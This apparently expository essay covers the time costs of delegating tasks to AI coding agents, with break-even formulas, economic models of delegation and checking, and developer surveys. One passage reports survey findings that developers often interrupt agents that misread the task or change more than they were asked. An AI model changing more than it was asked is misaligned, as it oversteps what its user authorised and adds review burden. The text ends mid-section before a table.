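# The cost of delegating work to AI agents, and when people do the task themselves

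## What it costs a person to hand a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, without instruction at each step. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can open files, run programs, read the results and change its approach until the task looks finished. Software developers use agents more than any other group, and the share who use them is growing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

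When a person hands a task to an agent, someone still has to write down what the agent should do, supply any information it can't find itself, and review the result. The human time and effort this takes is the delegation overhead. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the term more broadly to include computing costs. It also describes a "complexity floor", below which a task is so short, certain and unimportant that the overhead may exceed the task's value. Below that floor, it makes sense to bypass the agent, meaning to do the task oneself even though an agent is available.

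### One bug, from instruction to merged fix

Suppose the checkout page of a web shop crashes for some customers, and a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix it. In its documentation, Anthropic advises users to give the agent the command that reproduces the error, list any steps that lead to it, and say whether it happens every time or only sometimes.

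To hand over a task, a person writes a specification, which states what the agent should do, within what limits, and what counts as done. A short example is "Fix the crash, leave the payment code alone, all existing tests must still pass." In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and found that planning and instructing had largely merged. The developers wrote a plan and used it as the agent's first instruction. One developer usually included the situation, the success criteria and the things to watch out for. People still do most of this part of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that, in a typical session, people make most of the decisions about what to do and the agent makes most of those about how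 to do it.

The developer also knows things that no error message shows. Her team may be replacing the checkout module next month, or one odd-looking line may exist for a single large customer. Context is this knowledge of the project, the team or the purpose, which the agent must be told or must find out. When Anthropic (2025) interviewed its own engineers, one called the agent's lack of context the "cold start problem". The engineer knew a lot about the team's code that the agent didn't, and preferred doing the task to writing the perfect prompt.

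Leaving out context can also make an agent's work worse. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from many sectors, includes a trial with prompts cut to 42% of their length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where in the files to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse on them. Longer instructions do not always help, though. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compares plain prompts with explicit written agreements about the task, the agent's authority and the terms of acceptance, over 64 agent runs. On small, well-specified tasks, the agreements added to the cost of each run and gave the reviewer more evidence, but the agents did not need them to get the code right. Perhaps longer instructions help when they supply facts the agent would otherwise lack.

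Soon after the agent starts work, it stops to ask for permission. By default, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, a request to allow one action, before it changes a file or runs most commands. The example in Anthropic's documentation shows the command "npm test" with a note that it will run the test suite, and offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user doing so.

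Answering one of an agent's permission prompts takes a developer a few seconds, but having to stay available to answer them is a bigger burden. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as the drawback of the default settings, since a user cannot start a large task and walk away. Auto-approval addresses this by letting the agent act without asking each time. Many prompts also wear people down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop looking closely at what they approve, which Anthropic's engineers call approval fatigue.

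Besides writing the prompts, the developer may watch the agent's progress and interrupt it. The 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed step in mostly because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way (65%), has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or has changed more than they asked for (51%). Some of the people Park and colleagues observed did not watch the agent and planned their next task while it ran, and one watched YouTube. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) argues from his own experience as a developer that each time people return to an agent, they spend minutes recalling where the work stood and never recall it completely.

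The agent then reports that it has fixed the bug. Checking is the work a person does to find out whether it has. The developer reads the changed lines, runs the program and tries the checkout page. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the developers found it difficult to review changes that were large or spread over many files, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. A test that the agent can run by itself removes part of this work, because the agent can keep correcting its code until the test passes. The developer still has to judge whether the test covers what matters. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that without such a test "you become the verification loop", and every mistake goes uncorrected until a person notices it.

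If the fix is wrong, she has to correct or redo it (rework). She can explain the fault and let the agent try again, or repair the code by hand, but she has to check the result again either way. A participant in the study by Park and colleagues chose to make the repair by hand because "it was faster for me".

So far the fix exists only in her own copy of the code. To add it to the shop's code, she opens a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page for a pull request on the code-hosting site shows the changed lines, automated test results and colleagues' comments, and the team merges the change once it has satisfied the required checks and reviews. In human review, a person other than the author reads the pull request before the merge. A team can require this with a setting, described in GitHub's *Reviewing changes in pull requests*,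 that blocks the merge until a set number of people with the right permissions have approved it.

A developer can pass this overhead on to a colleague. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, the blogger apenwarr (2026) imagines a bug fix that takes 30 minutes by hand and 3 minutes with an agent. The developer can spend the other 27 minutes reading the code, which cancels the saving, or send it unread to a colleague, whose review will still take five hours, nearly all of it waiting. These numbers are one engineer's rule of thumb, but developers face this choice with every pull request.

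### Which costs grow with the task

Some of the overhead is nearly the same for every task. Opening a session, stating the aim and coming back to the result take a few minutes whether the agent changes two lines or two thousand. Other overhead grows with the task, because a larger change takes longer to read, a longer run brings more prompts and more occasions to interrupt, and a larger failure takes longer to fix. Writing the specification falls in between, since a bigger task requires more written decisions, but seldom in proportion to its size.

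Much of the context an agent needs applies to the whole project, so a person can explain it once instead of for every task. The developers whom Park and colleagues studied put what they had found themselves explaining into files such as AGENT.md, which guide the agent in later tasks. Permissions can work the same way. If the user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the program saves a rule that applies to future sessions in that project. If, hypothetically, a project file took an hour to write and saved four minutes of explanation per task, it would take 15 tasks to recover the hour. On a project with three tasks, writing the file would take more time than it saved.

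Managers have always had to weigh the effort of delegating, and Tomašev and colleagues review three ideas from the older theory on it: the principal-agent problem, in which the person who does the work has different aims from the person who assigned it; the span of control, or how many workers one manager can oversee; and transaction costs, the expense of negotiating and monitoring, which helps explain why firms do some work themselves and buy the rest. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, by Spinellis, finds that the duties are much alike whether the delegate is an employee, a supplier or an agent. Someone must specify the result, grant only the authority needed, follow progress, check the output and answer for it. But an agent may make thousands of changes before a person has finished one, so a small misunderstanding spreads fast. An employee remembers last month's explanation and grows into harder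 work, whereas an agent normally keeps no dependable memory of past tasks, which is why the project files matter. A conscientious employee may also object to an instruction, or notice that it is absurd even though it is formally correct. Managers have long practice in recognising inexperience or evasion in people, but little in recognising fluent reasoning from a false premise. If Spinellis is right, an agent saves its user waiting time but needs more explanation and more careful checking than a good colleague would.

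### The break-even rule

These costs combine into a simple rule. Delegate when

instructions + context + checking + (chance of failure × time to redo) < time by hand.

The rule assumes that the person does something else while the agent runs, notices every failure, and then redoes the task by hand from the beginning. A person who watches the agent or answers its prompts has to add the minutes spent doing so to the left side of the rule. The table applies the rule to invented figures, with a 25% chance of failure in every case.

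| Minutes of the person's time | Small task, checked | Large task, checked | Small task, not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Context | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Checking | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| Expected time to redo | 2.5 | 30 | 0 |
| **Cost of delegating** | **13.5** | **69** | **7** |
| Time by hand | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| Wrong results that go through | none | none | one in four |

If the person checks the agent's work, they do the 10-minute task themselves and delegate the 120-minute one. They would keep the 10-minute task even if the agent never failed, because giving instructions and context and checking the result take 11 minutes. A more reliable agent would change this only if it also needed less explanation or checking. A project file that already contains the context reduces the time needed to delegate the task to 9.5 minutes, slightly less than doing it. Delegating the 120-minute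 task would still save the person a little time if the agent failed two times in three.

The break-even point is the task size at which delegating and doing the task by hand take a person the same time. It equals F / (1 − p − v), where F is the fixed minutes spent on instructions and context, p is the chance that the agent fails, and v is the minutes of checking for each minute the task would take by hand. With F at 7 minutes and p and v both at 0.25, the break-even point is 14 minutes of work by hand. If p and v add up to 1 or more, delegating saves no time on a task of any size.

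OpenAI's researchers published nearly the same rule in an appendix to *GDPval*, for office work well beyond software. They added the model's running time, the expert's time to review the result, and the chance of failure multiplied by the time by hand; they left out the writing of the prompt. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average and the review took 109, so v was about 0.27. The older model GPT-4o beat the human expert's work in only 12.5% of cases, which puts the sum of p and v above 1, and on the researchers' calculation using it was slower than working without it. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and made the work 1.12 times as fast. Those win rates are now history. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, sets out the same trade-off as the "Equation of Agentic Work" in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, and works it with the later GPT-5.2, which tied or beat the experts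 72% of the time. On a seven-hour task with an hour for evaluation he gets an average saving of three hours. (An hour is a good deal less than the 109 minutes that OpenAI measured.)

Better models save more time only up to a limit. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every result, even a perfect model that answered instantly could make this work no more than about 3.7 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from checking faster or checking less.

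Two of the rule's assumptions are too simple, and they bias it in opposite directions. The chance of failure depends on the size of the task. In *GDPval*, the models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks grew longer, so the rule probably makes the large task in the table look too attractive to delegate. But a failure seldom means starting again from nothing. When graders reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost to the expert, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

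### Leaving out the check

In the last column of the table, the developer delegates the 10-minute task and does not check the result. This takes her 7 minutes, so a task she should have kept now looks worth delegating. She spends no time redoing failed work, but only because nobody has found the failures. One result in four is wrong and goes through to a colleague or to customers. Delegating saves her 3 minutes per task, so if her own fixes would have been right, the saving is gone once a wrong result takes more than 12 minutes, on average, to find and repair later. A crash in a shop's checkout could easily take longer than that.

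Lijo gives an example from outside software. Two analysts ask an AI model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking and finishes in six. The second analyst finishes 28 minutes sooner but leaves the two wrong figures in the brief. Lijo treats those 28 minutes as borrowed, because whoever finds the errors will have to deal with them. Formal models such as the one in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) therefore treat how thoroughly to check as a choice that a person makes together with the choice to delegate.

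A person who wants to spend less time on overhead can keep the small tasks, or hand them over and check the results less closely. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. It is harder to tell whether people save time on the tasks they delegate by checking less, because a record of working time can't distinguish a quick, competent check from no check at all unless someone also counts the errors.

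## Economic models of delegating and checking

The break-even rule counts only one person's time, but the person who saves time by not checking is often not the one who has to deal with the error. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model this mismatch. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and, if she does, how hard to check the result. Her employer (the "institution") wants the same result but has more at stake. The worker is rational and knows exactly how reliable the AI is, so any harm in the basic model comes from her incentives and not from misplaced trust.

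### The worker's choice

If the worker does the task by hand, she succeeds with probability p_w and pays a cost C in time and effort. If she delegates it and accepts whatever comes back, the result is right with probability p_a. She can also check it with some effort s, between 0 and 1. Checking catches a wrong result with probability φ(s), and she then redoes the task by hand, with her usual chance of success. When she delegates, therefore:

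chance of success = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

expected cost = s + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C

Checking has diminishing returns, because a quick look finds the glaring errors and finding the rest takes recalculation or outside sources. In their main example, Huang and colleagues use φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) for the share of errors caught at effort s, where α is the worker's checking skill. A worker with a skill of 1 catches a third of the errors at an effort of 0.25, half at 0.5, and two thirds at the maximum effort of 1.

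The worker gains 8 points for a success and loses 6 for a failure, a difference of 14 points. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, a difference of 26. The institution wants more checking than the worker does because errors hurt it more and because it bears only 30% of the burden of her effort, for instance through higher pay for a heavier workload.

### A worked example

In the example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A worker with efficiency β = 0.5 spends effort worth C = 5(1 − β) = 2.5 when she does the task by hand. If she delegates without checking, she saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. She loses 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 from the lower chance of success, which leaves her a net gain of 1.1. The institution loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 and gains 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 from her saved effort, a net loss of 1.85.

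When the worker catches an error, redoing the task gains her 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8 points. The AI errs on 35% of tasks, so catching every error would gain her 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 points per task. The first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α per unit, where α is her skill, so it gains her 5.6α points per unit. Each unit of effort also subtracts 1 point, so she checks only if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18.

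With a skill of 1, she keeps checking until the benefit of a little more effort only just offsets that effort. This happens when 5.6/(1 + 2s)² = 1, which gives an effort of about 0.68, and at that level she catches 58% of the errors.

| Task costing 2.5 by hand | By hand | Delegated, not checked | Delegated, checked with skill 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right result | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Worker's expected cost | 2.5 | 0 | 1.19 |
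| Worker's payoff | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.03 |
| Institution's payoff | 6.75 | 4.9 | 8.48 |

Compared with doing the task by hand, delegating it and checking the result gains the skilled worker about 2.0 points and the institution about 1.7. But the same formulas show that a worker whose skill is between 0.18 and about 0.37 does some checking, yet the institution would be better off if she had done the task herself.

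A worker who cannot check the AI's work at all does the task herself only if it takes her less than 1.4 in effort, the amount she loses through the AI's lower accuracy. The institution would want her to do it herself in every case the example allows. Its share of the saved effort would make up for its loss only if the task took her more than about 8.7 in effort, and the maximum in the example is 5.

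### Why small differences in skill cause jumps

A faster worker, for whom the task costs only 1, would lose 0.4 points by delegating without a check. She keeps the task unless checking can recover at least that much. With a skill of 0.34, checking recovers slightly too little, so she does everything by hand. With a skill of 0.36, she delegates everything and checks with an effort of about 0.75. Her checking effort jumps straight from zero to that level because a light check would not recover the 0.4 points. She delegates either all her tasks or none because the tasks are identical, so if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating the next is too.

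When she switches to delegating, the institution loses about 0.2 points per task. It would be better off if she were a slightly worse checker and kept working by hand, and this remains true until her checking skill reaches about 0.39.

A small difference in speed can also cause an abrupt switch. A worker with no checking skill does every task by hand if doing so costs her 1.39, but delegates every task unchecked if it costs her 1.41. The institution loses about 2.2 points as a result. Only the move from unchecked to checked delegation is smooth. For the worker with a cost of 2.5, checking effort rises steeply from zero at a skill of 0.18 to 0.49 at a skill of 0.3. If real workers behave anything like this, two colleagues of nearly equal ability could handle the same task in opposite ways, so a team average would not describe either of them.

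### Better AI and changed incentives

A more accurate AI often helps the institution, but it can also harm it. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The worker with a cost of 2.5 and no checking skill was already delegating everything, so the institution gains 1.3 points per task from the better results. The faster worker, with a cost of 1 and no checking skill, used to do the task herself. If she delegates now, she loses 0.7 points from lower accuracy but saves 1, so she delegates and comes out 0.3 points ahead. The institution loses 1.0 points because the success rate on her task falls from 75% to 70%.

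With this worker, the institution is worse off when the AI's success rate is between about 68% and 74%, slightly below her own. Below that range, she doesn't use the AI. Above it, the gap in accuracy is small enough that the effort she saves makes up for it.

Huang and colleagues also try moving one point of the reward for success from the institution to the worker. This helps with workers close to a boundary. A worker who cannot check and has a task cost of 1.45 goes back to doing the task herself, and the institution gains about 1.4 points. The worker with a cost of 2.5, who also cannot check, keeps delegating despite the extra reward, and the institution loses 0.65 points. To get her to do the task by hand, the institution would have to give her 11 of the 14 points it earns from a success. The results look better when the institution can set a different transfer for each worker, but part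 of that improvement is assumed, because this version of the model adds a benefit to the institution that grows with the square of the transfer.

Paying for the checking itself is more direct. If the institution pays the worker with a cost of 2.5 and a skill of 0.3 an additional 0.2 points per unit of checking effort, her effort rises from 0.49 to 0.75. The institution's loss, compared with work by hand, falls from 0.50 to 0.19, even after the payment. This requires the institution to observe effort, which is harder than observing time. If an employer paid for minutes spent on a review page, workers might spend the time there without checking much.

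The remaining option is to train a weak worker to meet the institution's standard. If equal improvements in checking skill and speed cost the same, improving checking skill is usually the cheaper way to do this.

### How well the results hold up

Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the jumps visible, so the sizes of the gains and losses can't be applied to any real workplace. But when they relax their assumptions one at a time, some workers in each version still delegate in a way that benefits them and hurts the institution.

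Some of the changes soften the result. If delegating a larger share of the work brings a growing cost of its own, some workers delegate only part of it, and the jump becomes a gradual change. Mixing easy and hard tasks also blurs the boundaries. Making a redo 20% cheaper changes almost nothing. A limit on time or attention makes matters worse, because some workers can then neither do the task by hand nor check it properly, so they delegate without checking. If the first bit of checking finds very little, even the move from unchecked to checked delegation becomes a jump.

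All these versions generously assume that a checker never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. The authors' data contain such mistakes. To show how one might fill in the model's values, they use records of a clinician reading chest X-rays, setting aside the 4.9% of cases in which the AI was right and the clinician was wrong. In the remaining 38 cases, the clinician matched the experts' labels 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, while the AI alone matched them 36.8% of the time. The clinician also took longer on average with the AI than without it. The authors attribute this largely to time spent using the software, subtract an estimate of that time, and arrive at a cost about a third lower than working alone. They present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test, and it would be a weak test because the time saving depends on that subtraction.

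### Tasks too small for a delegation procedure

The worked example also sets the cost of using the AI at zero, so it treats instructions and context as free. If these cost 1 point, a worker who cannot check the AI's work would keep any task that costs her less than 2.4 points to do by hand, up from 1.4. The worker with a cost of 2.5 would gain only 0.1 points by delegating.

The "complexity floor" of Tomašev and colleagues reflects the same kind of overhead, but for a full procedure in which the delegator (a person or another AI) negotiates terms, draws up a contract and arranges for someone to verify the result. They do not say how short, predictable or unimportant a task must be to fall below the floor. They propose a design for future systems and present no data on how people behave.

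Low stakes can also favour delegation. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker who cannot check the AI's work keeps a task if its cost is below a tenth of her stake in the outcome. If her stake is only 2 points instead of 14, she delegates anything that costs more than 0.2, because an error hardly matters to her. So the worker may keep a small, unimportant task if explaining it to the AI takes too long, and otherwise delegate it without checking the result.

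Tomašev and colleagues also see a limit at the other end. Where an error would be very serious, monitoring an AI closely enough may make it more expensive than a human delegate. For tasks whose results are hard to verify, they recommend splitting the work until someone can check the outcome of each piece precisely. This conflicts somewhat with the floor, since every split makes the pieces smaller and adds another handover.

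### Checking only the last step

The economic model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead suggests joining pieces of work together. It describes a job as a series of steps that a person does by hand or gives to an AI. When a person gives the AI a single step, they prompt it, check the output and repeat this until the output is right. When they give it several neighbouring steps as a "chain", they check only the output of the last one. For example, a data scientist might let an AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and read only the report.

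The expected cost of a chain is the time for one round of prompting and checking at the last step, divided by the probability that every step in the chain succeeds. The authors work through three steps:

| | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check once | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, steps 1 and 2 cost less by hand and step 3 costs less with the AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4. If the AI does all three as one chain, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The chain succeeds only about one time in four, so the person checks nearly four times on average, but each check costs 4 and the person no longer spends 25 on step 1. The AI does step 2, even though it gets it wrong 70% of the time, because having a person do it would break the chain.

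The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In one example, the AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI and costs 28, but if the two good steps are adjacent, the AI does both and the total falls to 24.2. Improving the AI may also have little effect until it makes a longer chain worthwhile. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that the tasks change under this model. A worker who used to have three tasks now has one, which makes it harder to compare what people keep before and after they adopt AI.

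In Demirer and colleagues' model, fewer checks do not lower quality, but only because the model assumes that a check at the end catches every error made along the way. It also assumes that this check costs no more than checking the last step alone. These assumptions may be nearly true for a program with a thorough test, but a person checking a finished report could miss that it was built on the wrong data. In the paper's three-step example, if the person had to check every step at its separate cost, each attempt would cost 32.5 and the chain about 127, compared with 35.4 for assigning the steps one by one. The whole chain costs less than the step-by-step assignment only if one check costs less than about 9. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that checking could cost more as a chain grows, but argue that chaining still saves time as long as the extra checking costs less than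 doing the added step separately.

They also look for chains in data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Across occupations, the average run of neighbouring steps done with AI is 1.45 steps long, which is short but longer than chance would produce. A language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation. Controlling for the kind of work, a step is about five percentage points more likely to involve AI when the step next to it does. In business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, people used AI less where the steps suited to AI were scattered, but the occupation data showed no clear effect. The authors call these findings associations, not causal effects. The data show where people used AI but not whether they checked anything between steps.

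### Checking as the scarce input

Both models so far give the worker as much checking time as she cares to pay for. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, look at the whole economy and treat human checking as the input that runs short. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of checking it is

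wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ the checker's experience.

A programmer learns of a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a venture was sound. Experience shortens the wait because experts can often tell early how something will turn out. Comparing each cost with what firms will pay gives the following four kinds of task.

| | Firms can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
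|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

More computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate but not cheaper to check, so more tasks end up in the upper right cell of the table. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will deploy AI on these tasks anyway, because a firm keeps the gain from unchecked work while others bear much of the risk. The worker with a cost of 2.5 and no checking skill made the same calculation, with her employer bearing the risk. Catalini and colleagues suggest liability rules that make the firm bear the cost of errors, which would raise the amount it is willing to spend on checking.

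In this model, people gain experience by doing the work or through simulated practice, and lose it over time. If AI takes over half the work that people used to learn from and nothing replaces the practice, experience eventually falls by half and, at the same wage, the cost of checking doubles. The authors call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They support it with a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others, but this finding does not directly measure how well anyone checks.

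The model's pessimism depends a good deal on its definitions and assumptions. The authors count any check a machine can do, such as running a test, as execution, so "checking" means only the part that still needs a person. They also count the expert's wage as a cost for the whole time until the outcome is known, on the grounds that she is liable throughout, although she can do other work while she waits. They assume that using AI to check AI makes undetected errors much more likely because both systems share the same blind spots, but they do not measure how often this happens. Because the values in the model are not estimated from data, it can explain why checking might become scarce but cannot predict how soon or in which occupations.

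### Learning, enjoyment, habit and wrong beliefs

People have reasons for doing a task themselves, or for not checking one they delegated, that these costs and payoffs do not include. The worked example shows roughly how much those reasons would have to matter to change the decision.

Huang and colleagues treat each task as a single event and leave out learning and the loss of skill. If doing the task by hand teaches the worker something, a worker who has a cost of 2.5 and cannot check does the task herself when the lesson is worth more than 1.1 points to her. She may well undervalue the lesson, since much of the benefit comes years later and may go to another employer. Catalini and colleagues model learning, but only for the economy as a whole, and their model does not show when an individual would keep a task for the practice.

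Enjoyment enters the model in the same place. If enjoying the task is worth more than 1.1 points to her, she keeps it. Enjoyment can explain almost any choice, so including it is useful only if someone measures it separately from the choice. Disliking the check may matter more. If checking is twice as unpleasant for the worker with a skill of 1, her effort falls from 0.68 to 0.34, and the institution's gain over work by hand falls from about 1.7 to 0.6.

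None of the models accounts for habit, because workers and firms work out the best choice afresh each time. For example, a skilled worker might mostly have delegated tasks on which she had less than about 5 points at stake. Not checking is the right choice for those tasks, even with a skill of 1. If, out of habit, she also doesn't check the task in the worked example, where 14 points are at stake, she loses 0.9 points compared with her best choice and the institution loses 3.6. She has only a weak reason to notice, because most of the loss falls on the institution.

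Of the factors their model omits, Huang and colleagues test only one, workers' wrong beliefs about how often the AI succeeds. If workers think it succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, more of them delegate in ways that harm the institution. If they think it succeeds only 60% of the time, they do more by hand, which prevents some of the harm but also some of the gains. Overconfidence can also hurt the worker herself. An overconfident worker with a cost of 1 and no checking skill expects to gain 0.3 points by delegating but loses 0.4, while the institution loses 2.3. Even a skilled checker with a cost of 2.5 reduces her effort slightly, from 0.68 to 0.60. Huang and colleagues hold these beliefs fixed, but in practice a worker who checks would see the AI's errors and could correct her estimate. A worker who has stopped checking learns of them only if a colleague or a customer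 complains.

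## Surveys of which tasks people keep for themselves

In the economic models, a worker keeps a task when the burden of delegating it outweighs the savings. In surveys, developers most often give the same reason for working without an agent, but about half also want to understand the problem or practise a skill, and some keep work because they enjoy it or are accountable for it.

Wu and colleagues asked developers who already use agents which tasks they keep for themselves. They recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers kept 203 of the 583 submissions. A valid response could earn six dollars, which may be why so many submissions were unusable.

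The researchers first removed 122 submissions, most of them incomplete, duplicated or from people who failed an attention check. Five came from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. The completion times of the remaining 379 social media responses fell into two groups, which a statistical model divided at about 13 minutes. The survey was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, and the researchers dropped the 251 faster responses. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses and rejected seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

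The time limit removed two thirds of one group, probably including some quick but honest developers. However, the main results were in the same direction among the Prolific respondents, none of whom were excluded by the limit. The survey has a bigger limitation as evidence of which tasks people keep, because it sampled only current agent users, half of whom use agents daily. It left out developers who tried agents, gave up, and now do all their work by hand.

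### Tasks that cost more to hand over

Fifty-nine percent of developers keep a task when it is faster or easier to do by hand, and 38% do so when further guiding and correcting an agent would take more effort than the task itself. Some of the latter group may decide this only after writing instructions and seeing a poor result.

Anthropic heard similar reasons a year earlier, when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One said they would probably not bother using Claude for a task of under 10 minutes. This is the closest these surveys come to a measured break-even point, but it is one person's impression from using the Claude 4 models of mid-2025. The engineer who described a "cold start problem" kept tasks because Claude lacked context, not because the tasks were small.

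Knowing a task well can make people either more or less likely to delegate it. Expertise makes a task harder to explain and quicker to do by hand, which may help explain why Anthropic's staff often delegated simple tasks in areas they knew little about. One of them said of familiar work that "it's often faster for me to do it". But some of their colleagues preferred to delegate in familiar areas, because they could tell whether the result was right.

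The break-even rule also assumes that someone would otherwise do the task by hand. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as small tools, data dashboards and repairs to badly structured code, would not have been done without it. All the time they spent on instructions and checking for this work was therefore added to their working day. Some staff also said tasks took them significantly longer with Claude, mainly because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written.

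Workday and Glean, which sell workplace software, have published surveys on the time employees spend correcting AI output. Both companies stand to gain if employers conclude that their current AI tools waste time, so the survey figures need support from records of actual work.

### Learning, enjoyment and responsibility

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Slightly more gave speed or ease as a reason. These percentages are shares of developers, so they don't measure how much work developers keep for each reason. Someone who keeps twenty small fixes a week because they are quick, and one hard problem a month for practice, would count once under each.

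People who keep a task in order to learn from it are also partly trying to save effort later. Anthropic's report on its staff describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One engineer occasionally solves a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when sure that Claude could solve it. Others were less worried, including one who said their skills were certainly fading but could come back if needed.

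Enjoyment is easier to separate from the cost of delegating. An engineer at Anthropic said that the more exciting a task was, "the more likely I am to not use Claude". But staff estimated that only 44% of their Claude-assisted work was tasks they would not have enjoyed doing. They must have handed over a good deal of work that they liked or at least didn't mind, so enjoyment alone was often not enough to make them do a task themselves.

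They also kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depend on knowledge of the organisation or on "taste". But between February and August 2025, the share of the company's Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. These figures are shares of Claude's use and don't measure how much design work people still did alone.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) asked Microsoft developers which parts of their work they wanted AI to take on over the next one to three years, and which they did not want it to handle. The study invited 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses and kept the 448 that passed its quality checks and contained a usable written answer. Three AI models sorted these answers by how much control the developer was willing to give up, and their results closely matched those of two researchers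 who sorted a sample by hand. In 74% of the answers, the developer would at most let AI produce work that took effect only after they approved it.

The developers also rated their tasks. Those who felt more responsible for a task still welcomed suggestions from AI but were less willing to let it produce the work. The odds of letting it do so fell by 18% for each standard deviation of felt responsibility. One developer said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Identifying with a task and enjoying it mattered later, when developers decided whether AI could go ahead without their approval, and lowered the odds of allowing this by 22%. Mentally demanding tasks raised those odds by 20%. How important a developer thought the task was made no clear difference.

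These effects were small, and the type of work mattered more. Developers were least willing to give up control over a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication. "It's a human thing that shouldn't be handed off to technology," one wrote about mentoring. Faster checking would not change that answer. But these are statements about what developers would accept, from people who chose to write a reason, and a developer with a deadline may accept more.

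### Developers disagree about what to delegate

Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much autonomy they actually give agents in each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The share who gave a 4 or 5 was 53% for testing, 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. Ratings covered the whole scale within each activity. Even in testing, 12% supervised the agent closely, and 13% let it work independently in planning.

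Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and each developer's own pattern across activities. For example, one developer may trust an agent with tests but not with documentation, and another the reverse. So the activity may matter a good deal to each developer, even though they don't agree on which activities to hand over.

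Similarly, in the Microsoft data, the task types, ratings and developer traits that Choudhuri and colleagues measured explain 7% of the variation in how much AI autonomy developers accept. The figure rises to 49% when the model also includes a general level of willingness for each developer.

This fits the economic model in which two workers of nearly equal skill treat the same task in opposite ways, but there are more ordinary explanations. Some people habitually choose high numbers on a rating scale, which would look like a difference between developers. Many agents also set permissions for a whole session or project, as Wu and colleagues point out, so a developer who wants the agent to have less autonomy for one activity has to change a setting. "Testing" covers both a two-minute check and a week's work, so none of this evidence shows whether developers keep the small tasks and delegate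 the large ones.

### Tasks outside software

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks, five from each of nine areas of life. They recruited participants through their own networks and Prolific between April and July 2026. Each participant saw one randomly chosen task from every area, which gave 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of the task participants would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The table shows two tasks from each area and the average answer for each task.

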